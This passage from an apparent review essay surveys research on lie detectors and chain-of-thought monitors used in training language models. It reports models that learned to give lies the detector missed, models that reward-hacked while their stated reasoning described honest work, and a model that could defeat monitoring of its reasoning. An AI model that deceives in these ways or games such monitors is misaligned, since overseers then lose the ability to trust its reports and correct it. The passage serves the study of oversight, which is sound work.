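points per answer, which beats the 1 point for honesty only if $t$ is below one-third. At $t = 0.57$ such a model would earn 0.29. The GRPO model nevertheless gave deceptive answers 93% of the time, so it must have learned to favour answers that the detector missed. (The calculation is approximate, because GRPO used a second model's predictions of these rewards.)

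Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that training can favour breaking a rule if doing so brings more expected reward than following it, even after penalties from an imperfect monitor. More training can also make a model better at evading the monitor, which changes the expected reward. In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, a lie that the detector never catches earns 2 points however accurate the detector is on average, so honesty is the best strategy only if the detector is perfect.

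An accurate detector still produced a mostly honest model, which Cundy and Gleave attribute to the training data containing too few undetected lies for the reward model to learn that such lies earn a high reward. Relying on this scarcity is less secure than removing the incentive to lie, and they expect larger models to need fewer examples to find that incentive.

Exploration explains much of the difference between the two methods. With DPO, deception stayed below 25% for realistic detectors. The paper reports that the lie is labeled the better response in 73% of pairs when the detector misses it and 5% when the detector catches it. At a detection rate of 82%, the lie would therefore be labeled the better response in about 17% of all pairs. The stated rewards imply 12% rather than 5% for caught lies, which raises the total to 23%. The DPO model's deception rate of 15% is close to the 17%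 estimate, which suggests that the model learned roughly how often lies were labeled better, but not which lies the detector would miss.

Keeping the model close to the original also helped. GRPO training includes an adjustable penalty for moving away from the original model. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, about 90% of answers were undetected lies when this penalty was weak, and deception fell towards zero as it became stronger. With a detector that caught about 90% of lies, the penalty's strength mattered much less, and for DPO it made no significant difference.

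The effect on behaviour depended on the conditions, even though the incentive was the same throughout. The experiments started from a model that its developers had already trained to be honest, so the good outcomes show that a detector can help keep a model honest. Making a deceptive model honest could be harder.

The follow-up by Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, tested much larger models. With a detector that caught 99% of lies in the training data, undetected deception made up 34% of answers from a model with 1 billion parameters, but only 14% from one with 405 billion. The trend is encouraging, but 14% is still high. If the detector had also caught 99% of the trained model's lies, at most 1% of answers would have been undetected lies. The detector's accuracy before training therefore seems to be a poor guide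 to its accuracy afterwards.

Detectors trained on other data raised more false alarms. When set to catch 90% of lies, a detector trained on the same kind of data wrongly flagged 0.3% of honest answers from a Llama model and 1.9% from a Qwen model. Detectors trained on two other data sets wrongly flagged 3.7% to 14% for Llama and 43% to 67% for Qwen. Making a detector less sensitive would reduce false alarms, but it would also catch fewer lies, and GRPO produced deceptive models when the detection rate was low.

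### Reasoning that omits the behaviour without any penalty

A chain of thought can fail to mention a behaviour even if nobody has trained against the text. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained pairs of models from the same starting point, on the same prompts. They rewarded one model in each pair for doing the task as stated and the other for something else, such as exceeding a word limit set in the prompt. Neither reward depended on the reasoning.

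Across three tasks and three starting models, the second kind of model did the unintended thing in 87% of cases, compared with 5% for the first kind. A monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of the cases where this happened. On the word limit task, some answers were three times too long, even though the reasoning was mostly about staying within the limit.

Yan and Hewitt's remedy changes the explanation to fit the behaviour. They had a language model infer from the training records what the reward was really for, and added its answer to the prompts during training. The models still learned the unwanted behaviour, but they discussed the real reward in their reasoning, and two measures of how well a monitor could detect the problem rose on average by 24 and 42 percentage points.

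A model's stated reasoning can omit something that influenced its answer even without a penalty, just as a gradient map can miss a tag that an ordinary network relies on. This makes it harder to blame a penalty for an uninformative chain of thought. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news report, describes tests by Anthropic in which a hint changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. But leaving out the hint doesn't make the whole text uninformative. The same article cites work by Zaman and Srivastava showing that a hint can shape the written steps even when they don't mention it.

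Keeping a model close to its original version may not help with reasoning as it did with Cundy and Gleave's lie detector. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a penalty for moving away from the original model led to models that cheated while their reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. One plausible reason is that the original model reasoned about solving the problem, so the penalty preserved that style of writing while the task reward changed the code. Cundy and Gleave's penalty applied to the answers themselves, which were the behaviour they wanted to keep honest.

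### How far does the comparison with gradients go?

Penalties on gradients and on stated reasoning have the same basic weakness. Both apply to a report about the model, so the model's behaviour has to be measured separately. An auditor can add or remove a hint and see whether the answer changes, just as they could add or remove a hospital tag. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, proposes interventions as one way to test whether a chain of thought reveals a model's behaviour. Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping a separate monitor out of training, which resembles checking a network with a saliency method that the developer did not penalize.

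A gradient is computed from the model's weights by a fixed formula, so bounding it over a whole range of inputs also limits how much the output can change across that range. A chain of thought is text that the model produces, and no formula connects its words to the computation behind the answer. Clean reasoning therefore gives no similar bound, however many examples an auditor reads.

A language model's stated reasoning can affect its answer, because the model reads the reasoning while writing the answer, whereas an image classifier never uses its saliency map. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, argue that the chain of thought is often unfaithful on easy tasks, where the model doesn't need it, but should be informative on tasks too hard to solve without it. Google's tests of its language model Gemini 4 Argon fit this argument. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports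 in *Gemini 4 Argon* that the model can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive to, but that doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. A penalty that changes the reasoning could therefore also change the behaviour, for better or worse.

Developers have mostly responded by trying not to train on the text. In the safety report that Mowshowitz quotes, Google says it avoids training against its monitors or using their outputs as a training signal. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) likewise recommends that, all else equal, companies avoid training reasoning to "look nice".

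A monitor may do better without seeing a model's stated reasoning. Exame reports a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of GPT-6 Astra's actions for violations. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI's documentation gives neither the number of records nor a reason for the difference, so the size of the effect is uncertain. In other tests Exame describes, the reasoning helped monitors find problems that the actions alone did not reveal.
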